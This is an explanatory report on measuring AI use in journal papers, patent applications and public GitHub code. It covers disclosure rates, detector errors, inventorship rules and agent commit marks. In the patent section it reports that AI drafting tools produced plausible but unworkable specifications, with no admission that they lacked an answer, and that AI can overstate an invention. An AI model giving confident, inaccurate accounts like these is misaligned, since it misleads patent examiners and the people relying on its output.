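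Springer Nature has reversed its position on whether authors should declare AI-assisted copy-editing. Its older rule, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, was that such editing "does not need to be declared". Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says it "should be declared" at the end of the paper. But the August 2026 version of its risk framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), puts polishing in the lowest risk class, for which it recommends disclosure without clearly requiring it.

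Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January (ICMJE, 2026). According to the blog Journal Metrics, authors must now disclose AI use when they submit, and a mention in the cover letter is not enough. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* goes further. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in November that every published manuscript must carry an explicit AI statement. If this applies even to authors who used no AI, readers will no longer have to guess what a missing statement means.

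The Association for Computing Machinery allows AI-generated content in papers, but its use "must be fully disclosed in the Work". Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy. Most of those conferences borrowed from the policy of one of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure statement must contain.

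arXiv announced a penalty in May 2026, but for careless work rather than for failing to disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI output with problems such as invented references.

### How often authors disclose

Estimates of the share of papers that disclose AI use range from 0.1 to 64 percent. The estimates cover different fields and periods, and the researchers looked for disclosures in different places.

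*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched 75,172 papers from highly ranked journals for statements about AI help with writing. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a random sample of engineering articles, including some from subscription journals.

Two medical publishers ask everyone who submits a manuscript whether they used AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counted the answers at BMJ Group, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted them at the JAMA Network. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) searched for disclosures in the full text of working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication. Mohapatra and Pruthi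 used an LLM to extract disclosure statements from papers at two computer science conferences.

| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals (He and Bu) | 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network submissions (Perlis and colleagues) | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| Engineering journals (Cokyasar) | 2025 | 3.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions (AlFayyad and colleagues) | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
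| Economics working papers (Fourie) | July to October 2026 | About 20% |
| EMNLP accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2025 | 40% |
| ICLR submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2026 | 64% |

The lowest figure is an average over a period when disclosure was growing quickly. He and Bu found only 76 disclosures, but the rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. They report that, by then, 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That ratio divides an estimated share of AI text by a share of papers, so the number of papers with at least some AI text could be much higher.

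He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies, and found that AI text became more common at about the same rate in both. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from those journals. The policies therefore seem to have done little to encourage disclosure, although 76 papers is a small sample.

The disclosure rate researchers find depends on where they look. Perlis and colleagues report that 4.1 percent of submissions to *JAMA Network Open* declared AI use on the submission form. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found AI help with writing disclosed in the acknowledgements of only 15 of 7,251 articles that the journal published from January 2022 to March 2025, or 0.2 percent. The second count includes articles from before ChatGPT and excludes AI help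 with analysis, but these differences probably don't explain a twentyfold gap. Some declarations may never reach the published article. The publisher also matters, since four in five of the disclosures Cokyasar found came from one publisher.

### Comparing disclosures with detector results

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use and has run an AI-text detector on their manuscripts. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector found AI text in 23 percent of the abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals in 2024. It flagged only 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false positives explain very little of the 23 percent.

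Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature that less than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use. This is probably a share of the authors who seemed to have used AI, because in the first half of 2025 the detector flagged 36 percent of abstracts, and authors disclosed AI use in 9 percent of all submissions, a quarter as many. Some authors who disclosed AI use may not have been flagged, so the disclosure rate among flagged authors could be even lower.

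Wolfrath and colleagues compared AI-use disclosures in 7,251 articles with the results of the detector Originality.ai. The detector flagged 195 articles, but only six of those, or 3 percent, disclosed AI use. It missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use.

Those 15 articles can also be used to estimate how many AI-assisted articles the detector missed. If it catches 40 percent of them, as it did among those that disclosed AI use, the 195 flags imply about 490 AI-assisted articles in total. This estimate ignores false positives and assumes that authors used AI in much the same way whether or not they disclosed it. Because the sample is only 15 articles, the detector's true sensitivity could be between about 16 and 68 percent, which would put the total between about 290 and 1,200.

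In economics, the papers that disclose AI use and the papers that detectors flag barely overlap. Fourie found that a detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and that about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed it. About four in five disclosures mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose.

Authors disclosed AI use in 64 percent of ICLR 2026 submissions, while Pangram rated only 9 percent of submissions as more than half AI-generated. The two figures are compatible because 96.5 percent of the disclosures mentioned editing.

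A disclosure can also be inaccurate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. According to the statement, an LLM had helped only with language and had no part in the ideas or methods. That may be true of some of the papers, but the authors evidently did not write the statement to describe their own work.

### What a disclosure rate can show

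If every disclosure is truthful, then:

disclosed share = true share × probability of disclosing

If 4 percent of authors disclose using AI, then 80 percent may have used it and one in 20 of them said so, or 8 percent may have used it and half said so. The disclosed share is only a minimum estimate of how many authors used AI.

Trends in disclosure are just as ambiguous. At the JAMA Network, the share of manuscripts declaring AI use rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. If actual use matched Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedical papers, 19 percent for 2023 and 77 percent for 2025, then authors who used AI would have become less likely to disclose it, with the share doing so falling from about 8 percent to 5 percent.

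But manuscripts often take months to appear in print, and allowing for that delay reverses the conclusion. If the September 2023 submissions are compared with papers published in 2024 (52 percent), and the May 2025 submissions with papers published in December 2025 (89 percent), the probability of disclosing rises from about 3 percent to about 5 percent.

A rule change can also raise the share of papers that disclose AI use, even if authors use AI no more than before and are no more honest about it. Suppose that 60 percent of authors use an LLM only to polish their prose, another 10 percent use it for more than that, and half of those who must disclose do so. If polishing is exempt, 5 percent of papers disclose AI use. If the publisher ends the exemption, as Springer Nature has done, the figure rises to 35 percent.

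Low disclosure rates are weaker evidence of rule-breaking than they look. AlFayyad and colleagues contrast the 5.7 percent disclosure rate at BMJ Group with surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers said they used AI. But a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript.

### Why authors stay silent

Authors may not know whether they have to disclose their use of AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure if AI helped to "revise" or "edit" a text but not if it only checked the grammar. An LLM asked to correct a paragraph may both fix the grammar and revise the text.

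Authors may also fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. Matsubara suggests that authors may worry that disclosing AI help with a well-written paper will lower its score. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing translation could reveal to reviewers that an author is not a native English speaker. Evanko and Di Natale found that AACR journals were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts before peer review if they contained AI text. This doesn't show that editors penalised AI use, since people writing weaker papers may rely on it more.

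Some authors forget what AI contributed to their work. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people came up with ideas and wrote sentences, with or without AI. A week later, many misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Researchers often complete the disclosure form months after they did the work.

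Journals can rarely check whether authors have disclosed their use of AI, because detectors analyze only the text. An author who expects even a small penalty for disclosing, and almost no chance of being caught if they don't, has a reason to say nothing.

### How disclosure affects readers

Experiments suggest that readers' reactions depend on what the author discloses. In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, people rated research abstracts with different statements about human and LLM involvement. Abstracts described as written by a person and edited by an LLM got the highest ratings for clarity, while those described as fully LLM-written got the lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no statement, readers speculated about who or what had written it, and adding a statement increased their trust.

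Reif and colleagues, cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, found that people viewed employees who used AI as less competent and less motivated than employees who got help from other people. The study was about workers in general, and it concerned judgements of a person rather than a text.

Together, these results suggest that authors gain from admitting to light editing and lose from admitting to more extensive use. The disclosures at ICLR fit that pattern, since nearly all mention editing and almost half also list tasks that AI did not do. But editing may appear so often because it is the most common use. The experiments also don't show whether disclosure changes reviewers' decisions about real submissions.

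### Making declarations more useful

Disclosure is still worth requiring because it is often the only evidence of AI's role in the ideas, analysis and code. It can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if a detector's result leads to a false accusation of breaking a venue's rules, the author can cite a disclosure made earlier.

Disclosure statements would be more useful if they specified what the AI contributed and at which stage of the research. The views of journal editors in a panel discussion reported in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) support this, though the editors did not agree on a single reporting rule for all uses.

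Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while writing or editing code scored 2.96 and polishing text scored below 2.5. Polishing text is the use that authors disclose most often, though the respondents saw little need to disclose it. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5 and optional for those below 2.5. In their template, authors state whether they used AI for each task that requires disclosure and how they checked the results.

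A structured form can also help authors remember how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one, DAISY, that asks about each stage of the research and writing and then drafts a statement. They tested it with 31 academics, whose statements were more complete with the form than without it. The participants felt no less comfortable with the statements it produced. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes another scheme, GAIDeT, which lists the tasks that authors delegated to AI and how much human oversight each one requires.

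Better disclosure forms would make authors' answers more detailed but not necessarily more honest. A journal could audit a random sample of submissions to estimate how many authors don't disclose their AI use. Elsevier already advises authors to keep records of their AI use, which may include prompts and annotated drafts, and says editors can ask for those records.

Suppose a journal audits 300 random submissions and finds that 150 involved AI use that the authors should have declared, but only 15 declared it. The journal would estimate that 50 percent of submissions involve such use, give or take about six percentage points, and that authors disclose it 10 percent of the time, with a plausible range of 6 to 16 percent. It could use the 10 percent figure to interpret its overall disclosure rate, and repeat the audit each year to see whether AI use or authors' willingness to disclose it had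 changed.

The sample has to be random. If the journal audited only papers that a detector had flagged, it would miss most papers in which AI wrote the code and a person wrote the text. Authors with something to hide might refuse to take part or delete their records. If 30 of the 300 refused, the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 60 percent. The journal could reduce this problem by promising that the audit would not affect whether it accepted the paper, but the audit would then do less to deter authors from hiding their AI use.

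## Patents: AI-drafted text and AI-made inventions

Unlike journals, most patent offices don't ask applicants about AI use, so there is no disclosure rate to start from. The readily available statistics on "AI patents" count inventions that are themselves AI technology. They don't show how many applications an LLM drafted or how many inventions an AI system came up with.

The number of patents about AI can differ completely from the number produced with AI. A better image generator counts as an AI patent even if an engineer invented it and wrote the application without any help from AI. If ChatGPT designs a bicycle lock and drafts the application, the patent is counted under locks rather than AI.

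### Patents about AI

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted 37,808 patent families on generative AI published in 2025, about twice the 18,862 published in 2024. A family is the group of applications and patents that cover one invention in different countries. The generative AI families made up 8.7 percent of the more than 435,000 families on AI of any kind.

This count depends on definitions. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* counts 209,518 AI patent applications filed in 2025, about 48,000 (23 percent) of them for generative AI. Its AI total is less than half of WIPO's, but its generative AI total is higher. One reason is that IFI Claims counts applications filed during the year, while WIPO counts patent families published during the year.

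One company's count of patents about AI may also reflect AI drafting. The Japanese company SoftBank had 2,985 patent families on generative AI, almost all published in 2025, making up about 8 percent of that year's generative AI families. WIPO links them to SoftBank's strategic shift towards AI. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), by an Australian patent specialist, mentions reports that AI probably also helped produce the filings.

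### What text analysis has achieved

A patent application has a short abstract, a specification that explains how to make and use the invention, and claims that define what the patent would stop others from doing. Most work on detecting AI text has used abstracts.

*A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts written by human* (2026) compares 500 abstracts from Taiwanese applications filed in 2020, before ChatGPT, with versions that ChatGPT wrote from the title or the original abstract. It uses measures from ecology, treating words and phrases as species. One is the standardised type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, usually averaged over stretches of equal length. Another is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each word's share of the text. A text with four equally common words has an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four makes up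 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the entropy is 1.36 bits.

A few such measures separated the human abstracts from ChatGPT's about as well as a classifier built on BERT, a neural language model. But according to the study, these results are specific to its controlled conditions. A real applicant might give an LLM laboratory notes and drawings, then edit the result. The study also used texts of known origin, so it does not estimate how many real applications involve AI.

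Vocabulary should be compared over equal lengths of text, because words repeat as a text grows and the ratio of different words to total words falls. In an earlier study, *On the Gap Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Patent Texts*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write abstracts from the claims of about 47,000 English and 68,000 Chinese patents. They concluded that people use a more diverse vocabulary, because this ratio was twice as high in the human English abstracts. But ChatGPT's abstracts averaged 574 words and the human ones 259, and ChatGPT used more different words in total. Length doesn't so easily explain why nouns made up 34 percent of the human English text and 29 percent of ChatGPT's.

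Claims are much harder to classify than abstracts appear to be. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) tested three open detectors on 500 European telecommunications patents and 500 LLM-written counterparts. The detectors wrongly flagged 61 to 81 percent of the human-written claims. Binoculars flagged 78 percent, although Park, Jeong and Kim found that it flagged almost no human-written academic manuscripts. In three other technical fields, the average false positive rate was 85 percent.

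Banerjee attributes this to the European Patent Convention, which requires claims to be clear and concise. Attorneys therefore write them in predictable language, which these detectors treat as a sign of AI. Replacing the small models inside the detectors with larger ones didn't solve the problem.

Banerjee also built a classifier from seven measures of linguistic complexity. It was right 74 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 28 percent. If the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, the classifier detected about 76 percent of the AI texts. At those rates, it would flag 28 percent of a collection with no AI text and 33 percent of one with 10 percent AI text, so the share flagged would hardly distinguish the two collections.

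### Templates and the publication delay

A population-level estimate of AI-drafted text needs a stable baseline of human-written text, even though it doesn't need to classify individual claims correctly. Attorneys' templates make that baseline harder to find, because one change to a firm's standard text can alter thousands of applications at once.

A change in one firm's template can be mistaken for AI use. Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of human specifications and 55 percent of AI ones. If a firm that files 5 percent of all applications adds the word to its template, the overall rate rises to 14.5 percent (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100). The mixture formula then gives an AI share of 10 percent (4.5/45), even if nobody used AI. Using many words would reduce the error, but a new template can change many of them at once. Researchers could compare each firm's new applications with its older ones,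 though they would still have to separate AI use from a rewritten template.

Patent text also reaches researchers late. Offices typically publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so in early December 2026 most applications first filed since June 2025 were still unpublished. arXiv papers usually appear within days of submission. In December 2025, Patentology looked for published Australian applications from the previous year that seemed to be AI-drafted and found none, but most of that year's self-filed applications were not yet public.

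Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of the AI-drafted share of any patent office's filings. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports, using the word-frequency method, that LLMs accounted for up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. Patents have different writers and follow different rules, so that figure can't be applied to them.

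Patent offices are best placed to produce an estimate, because they hold every application from the day it arrives. They could test detectors on their own older filings, or survey a random sample of applicants and promise not to use the answers in examination.

### A surge in Australia

The best available evidence on AI drafting is indirect. Australian inventors can file a provisional application, which secures an early date for the invention and gives them 12 months to file a complete one. IP Australia doesn't examine the substance of provisional applications (*Provisional patents and early-stage innovation*, 2026).

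In the first ten months of 2025, people without an attorney filed 2,563 provisional applications in Australia, up from 993 in the same months of 2024. The number filed through attorneys barely changed, at 2,416. Patentology found no other year since 1995 in which self-filed applications outnumbered those filed through attorneys, and considers cheap generative AI the only plausible explanation. According to Baxter's *Australian IP Report 2026*, IP Australia's annual report also links AI drafting tools to a 58.1 percent rise in all provisional applications in 2025.

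Inventors filed an average of 934 applications themselves in the first ten months of each year from 2020 to 2024, so the excess in the same months of 2025 was 1,629. If AI caused all of the excess, it led to about a third of the provisional applications that inventors or attorneys filed in those months of 2025. This estimate of extra applications is a poor measure of the share of AI-drafted text, because it leaves out attorneys who draft with AI and inventors who used AI but would have filed anyway. It also can't show whether AI only wrote up a person's invention or suggested the invention too.

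Many of these applications will probably go no further. Patentology found in 2017 that more than 90 percent of self-filed provisional applications led to no further action. Standard applications, which can become patents, fell by 0.4 percent in 2025 (Patentology, 2026). EIP's *National offices report increases in national patent applications throughout Europe* describes a notable increase in individuals filing without professional help in Sweden and Norway. But Managing IP's *Is AI creating a bottleneck in the biotechnological and pharma fields?* found no significant rise in total European applications between 2020 and 2025.

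Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted patents in blind tests. If a firm switched to AI drafting but filed the same number of applications, filing totals would not show the change.

### Only people can be inventors

Stephen Thaler named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of a food container and applied for patents in several countries. The European Patent Office (EPO) concluded that only a human can be an inventor, and its Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeals in December 2021. The US appeals court for patent cases reached the same conclusion in 2022. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, note that South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office checks only whether the forms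 are in order.

The US patent office (USPTO) issued its current rules, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, in November 2025. Its 2024 guidance required a person to have made a significant contribution to the invention, judged by a test that courts developed for human co-inventors. The new guidance withdraws that approach because an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a co-inventor.

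The test is now conception, the same as for any other invention. A person must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", and a general goal or research plan isn't enough. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even if it generates ideas. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law hasn't changed, since both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions. But they also argue that the office is steering examiners towards a more flexible reading.

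Neither the USPTO nor the EPO normally investigates who had the idea. The USPTO presumes the named inventors are the real ones. The EPO checks that the named inventor is human, but not that the right person was named. Counting AI inventors in official records would therefore give a share close to zero, however much AI contributed.

Shchetynin and colleagues report that most jurisdictions don't require patent applicants to explain how they made an invention. Steptoe's *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It* explains that US applicants have no general duty to tell the patent office that they used AI for drafting, but a human must sign nearly everything they file. US applicants must still disclose information they know to be material to patentability, which could include evidence that no person conceived the invention. At the EPO, applicants are responsible for any LLM-assisted content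 they submit, according to Banerjee.

### Why an honest record is risky

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. It proposes one, she tests it, and it works. If she writes in her notebook that the system supplied the structure, a competitor could argue that she had only a research goal and that nobody conceived the invention. The patent is easier to defend if she describes the system as one of several tools she used to reach her own idea. The guidance doesn't settle such a case, because it allows tools to generate ideas but still requires a human to have conceived the invention.

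If a US patent application names an AI system as a co-inventor, examiners must reject every claim. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the US version must list only the person, even if the other country allowed the AI to be named.

*USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends documenting the human contribution and not naming AI systems in application materials. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, advises companies to audit patents with documented AI involvement and correct any errors in the listed inventors before a challenger finds them. A company can follow this advice honestly and may keep better records than before. But the records are meant to prove what people did, so they are likely to understate what AI did.

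The usual way to correct a patent that omits an inventor also fails for AI. A scientist left off by her employer can go to court, but Shchetynin and colleagues point out that an AI system can't. A competitor could still challenge the patent but would first need evidence from inside the company. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* calls treating AI as a mere laboratory tool a legal fiction that may soon become untenable, and argues that owners should be able to file without naming an inventor.

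Patent applications that disclose AI's role aren't always rejected for it. Perritt (2025), in *Patenting an AI-Generated Infringement Detector*, had ChatGPT design and draft an invention, then filed it in the United States with an account of how he had used the system. The examiner didn't object to AI's role but rejected the application for other reasons, including obviousness. This was a single application under the earlier guidance, and it never became a patent, so no competitor had reason to attack it. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an applicant must name a human inventor but may add that this person directed an AI system to generate the invention.

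Shchetynin and colleagues propose filing patent applications in several countries for inventions with known and varying degrees of AI involvement, to create test cases for the courts. Researchers now lack a set of patents with known levels of AI contribution, and these filings would provide one.

### Specifications that look right

Inventors get a patent in return for explaining their invention well enough that a skilled person could reproduce it. *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* (Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette, 2025) tested whether AI tools could write specifications that seem to meet this requirement. The study used ChatGPT-4o and two specialised patent tools, Edge and Vaero, on four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two existed and two were hypothetical, with no known way of making them work.

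The tools generally described the existing technologies in enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, though with some errors. None of the tools produced a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies. They produced credible but wrong or speculative specifications rather than a statement that they had no answer. Fang, a former US patent examiner, says in a Stanford University article that the specifications for both kinds of technology would often have passed examiners' current level of scrutiny.

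The test covered only four technologies and used tools from 2024. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the blind tests that Law360 describes don't show whether they do, because an attorney can prefer a draft without knowing whether the device would work. The National Law Review also warns that AI can exaggerate a real invention by describing a narrow contribution in broader, more polished language that goes beyond what the inventors conceived.

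Fluent technical detail is therefore poor evidence that anybody has made an invention work. If examiners grant a patent on a specification that doesn't work, the patent's owner could block researchers who later solve the problem. Examiners could also refuse a patent on a real invention because an earlier AI-written document seems to describe it already.

Ouellette and colleagues recommend that inventors build some version of their invention before filing or meet stricter disclosure requirements. They also want better training for examiners, help from outside experts and more than the current nine months to challenge a patent's disclosure. These measures test whether the invention works, so they don't depend on detecting AI text.

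Closer checking would take time that American examiners may not have. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the backlog reached 838,000 applications in January 2025, and that efforts to reduce it put the quality of examination at risk. Examiners do have an LLM tool, SCOUT, which summarises applications and looks for problems under the section of the law that covers disclosure, according to OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*.

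## Public code on GitHub: from under 1 percent to about a third

Many coding agents leave a visible trace when they change a project, so people can count AI's share of public code more directly than its share of papers or patents. Several people did this for GitHub in 2026, and their results ranged from under 1 percent to about a third. Most of these numbers are probably right for what they cover, but they use different units and samples, and all of them miss AI work that leaves no trace.

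### How agents mark their work

A commit message can end with a line beginning "Co-authored-by", which names a second contributor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds such a line naming Claude, while the person running it remains the commit's author. "Assisted-By" and "Generated by" lines are used similarly.

GitHub's Copilot agent instead has its own account, which is listed as the author of its commits and opens its pull requests. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which describes an index of coding agents' public output, treats counts based on such accounts as exact and counts of co-author lines as estimates.

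Agents also leave traces outside the commits. They usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes that somebody later merges into the main code. Codex starts its branch names with a standard prefix unless the user changes it. Many projects also contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests.

False positives are rare. *Agentic Much?* used 196 rules to search for traces of 63 agents, and Amplifying reports that the paper's manual checks found between 0.25 and 2 percent of matches to be wrong, depending on the type of trace. Nesbitt (2026), who scanned the projects behind widely used software packages, found that some "Assisted-By" lines credited a human programmer, and so accepted these lines only if they named an AI tool or model.

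### What removes the marks

Missed AI work is a much bigger problem. Programmers can turn the marks off, for example in Claude Code's settings file. Squashing commits can also delete the agent's name, as happened with Codex in one of the counts described earlier.

Some AI-written code carries no sign of its origin. If a programmer pastes a function from a chatbot into a file, the commit looks the same as if the programmer had typed the code. Autocomplete suggestions leave no trace either. Amplifying tracks 35 agents and can find no public sign of 13 of them, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI, because their work appears under the programmer's name.

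An agent that adds a co-author line to every commit will therefore look far more popular than one that rarely does, even if people use both equally. In Nesbitt's scan, the number of commits with a Claude Code co-author line rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. Over the same months, Cursor's rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. Anthropic released two new models in February, which may explain the jump, but the figures leave out people who used Cursor or Copilot without a co-author line.

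### The counts from 2026

Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) summarises Paul Kinlan's count of all public commits on GitHub. In the week of 16 March 2026, 2.6 million of 57.8 million commits (4.5 percent) carried Claude Code's mark, up from 0.7 percent in the week of 29 September 2025. All AI coding tools together came to roughly 5 percent in March.

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, covers 15 projects that much other software depends on. Of their roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, only dozens had an AI agent as author or a co-author line naming an AI tool.

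RedMonk says its numbers, if wrong, are too low. That is true for the number of commits AI contributed to, but the numbers could overstate how much code AI wrote, because a person may have written most of a commit marked as AI-assisted.

The highest figure for purely public work comes from Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which repeatedly samples the 1,000 newest public pull requests and pools the results over seven days. In the period to 27 September 2026, 32.5 percent of the sampled pull requests carried a mark left by an agent. Amplifying keeps its exact search queries private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

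GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), gives a still higher figure. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), more than 40 percent of the pull requests opened in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. *Octoverse* totals generally include private projects.

| Count | Period | Unit | Sample | Share with AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
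| RedMonk | January to June 2026 | Commits | 15 infrastructure projects | Under 1% |
| Nesbitt | January to June 2026 | Commits | Projects behind widely used packages | 4.13% |
| Kinlan, in Conffab | Week of 16 March 2026 | Commits | All public commits (Claude Code only) | 4.5% |
| *Agentic Much?* | To 21 February 2026 | Projects | 128,018 projects | 22–29% |
| Amplifying | To 27 September 2026 | Pull requests | Newest public pull requests | 32.5% |
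| GitHub | September 2026 | Pull requests | Apparently public and private | Over 40% |

The dates explain part of the spread, because agent use grew quickly. In Nesbitt's sample, the share of commits with a mark rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Nearly all of that rise occurred by March, though, so timing can't explain why two counts of the same six months differ more than fourfold.

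### The effect of the unit

A project counts as using agents if it has even one trace of an agent, so the share of projects is nearly always higher than the share of commits. In Nesbitt's data for the year to 29 July 2026, 2.9 percent of commits had an AI mark, but 19 percent of active projects had at least one such commit.

A longer period also raises the share of projects with a trace of AI use, since each project has more chances to leave one. In July alone, 15 percent of the active projects in Nesbitt's scan had a marked commit. *Agentic Much?* searched more than a year of history and also counted instruction files, which 12 percent of its projects had.

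Agents' share of pull requests is higher than their share of commits because several agents deliver their work by opening a pull request, while people working alone often commit straight to the main code. For example, if agents open 30 of a site's 100 pull requests, each pull request contains two commits, and people make another 400 commits without opening one, agents account for 30 percent of pull requests but only 10 percent of commits (60 of 600).

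Agents also differ in how they divide their work. Jules, Google's agent, averages about 3.4 commits per pull request and the Copilot agent about 2, according to Amplifying, while Replit's agent saves a checkpoint after every instruction. If an agent started committing more often, AI's share of commits could therefore rise even if no one wrote more code. None of these units measures how much of the code AI wrote, but GitHub reports that pull requests started by agents are somewhat broader. About 87 percent of them change more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the rest (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

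### The effect of the sample

Nesbitt tested how much the choice of projects and the choice of marks each contributed to the gap with RedMonk. Nesbitt scanned RedMonk's 15 projects and a set of 5,682, first for RedMonk's two kinds of mark and then with two more kinds added, "Assisted-By" lines and tool-specific formats.

| Projects | RedMonk's two kinds of mark | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
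| Nesbitt's 5,682 | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Changing the projects added about three percentage points, while counting the extra marks added only about half a point. Still, the extra marks almost doubled the result for RedMonk's projects, and they can matter even more within a single project. In go-git, a library for working with commits, 269 of 731 commits had some AI mark, but only 12 met RedMonk's definition.

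RedMonk deliberately favoured projects in C, an old programming language common in basic infrastructure. Nesbitt's set consists of the packages that other packages depend on most, so it includes more small, new and company-run projects. Both are reasonable samples of important software, but neither represents GitHub as a whole.

A few projects can also dominate the result. Two of RedMonk's 15 projects supplied 71 of the 94 marked commits Nesbitt found there. In Nesbitt's sample, the ten projects with the most marked commits supplied 41 percent of the total, and four-fifths of the active projects had none.

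Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had an AI share of 6.84 percent, the highest of any large group of packages. But nearly all of the marks came from Microsoft's own projects, mostly from its Copilot agent. When Nesbitt left those projects out, the share fell to 0.88 percent. The 6.84 percent average is therefore misleading as a measure of .NET programmers in general, because it mostly reflects one company's policy.

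### How much the marks miss

Instruction files give a rough idea of how many projects use agents without marking any commits. Nesbitt found such files in 353 projects, and 228 of those, or 65 percent, also had a marked commit during the year. If the same share of all projects that use agents have a marked commit, the 687 projects with marks imply a total of about 1,060 projects using agents, or 30 percent of active projects instead of 19 percent.

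This estimate may be too high, because some of the 353 projects may have prepared for an agent and then never used one. It may also be too low, because teams that publish their instructions may be more willing to leave the marks on. Looking only for instruction files would be worse, since in the same comparison two-thirds of the projects with marked commits don't have one.

GitHub's figures suggest that its detection misses some agents too. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, which implies about 18 million in March. Those were 17 percent of March's total, so people and undetected agents opened about 90 million that month. By the same calculation, they opened up to 165 million in September. An increase of up to 80 percent in six months would be surprising without help from AI, though people may have opened more pull requests themselves.

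GitHub's count also seems to include a lot that outsiders can't see. The six agents in *Agent Trends* opened about 2.1 million marked public pull requests in one week of October, while 110 million a month is about 26 million a week. Most of the difference is probably private work, so the 40 percent shouldn't be read as an update of Amplifying's 32.5 percent.

### Dividing by the wrong total

Kinlan's 4.5 percent would fall to 0.9 percent if the same 2.6 million marked commits were divided by a different total, 275 million. GitHub was receiving that many commits a week, according to its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, whom Willison (2026) quoted in April 2026.

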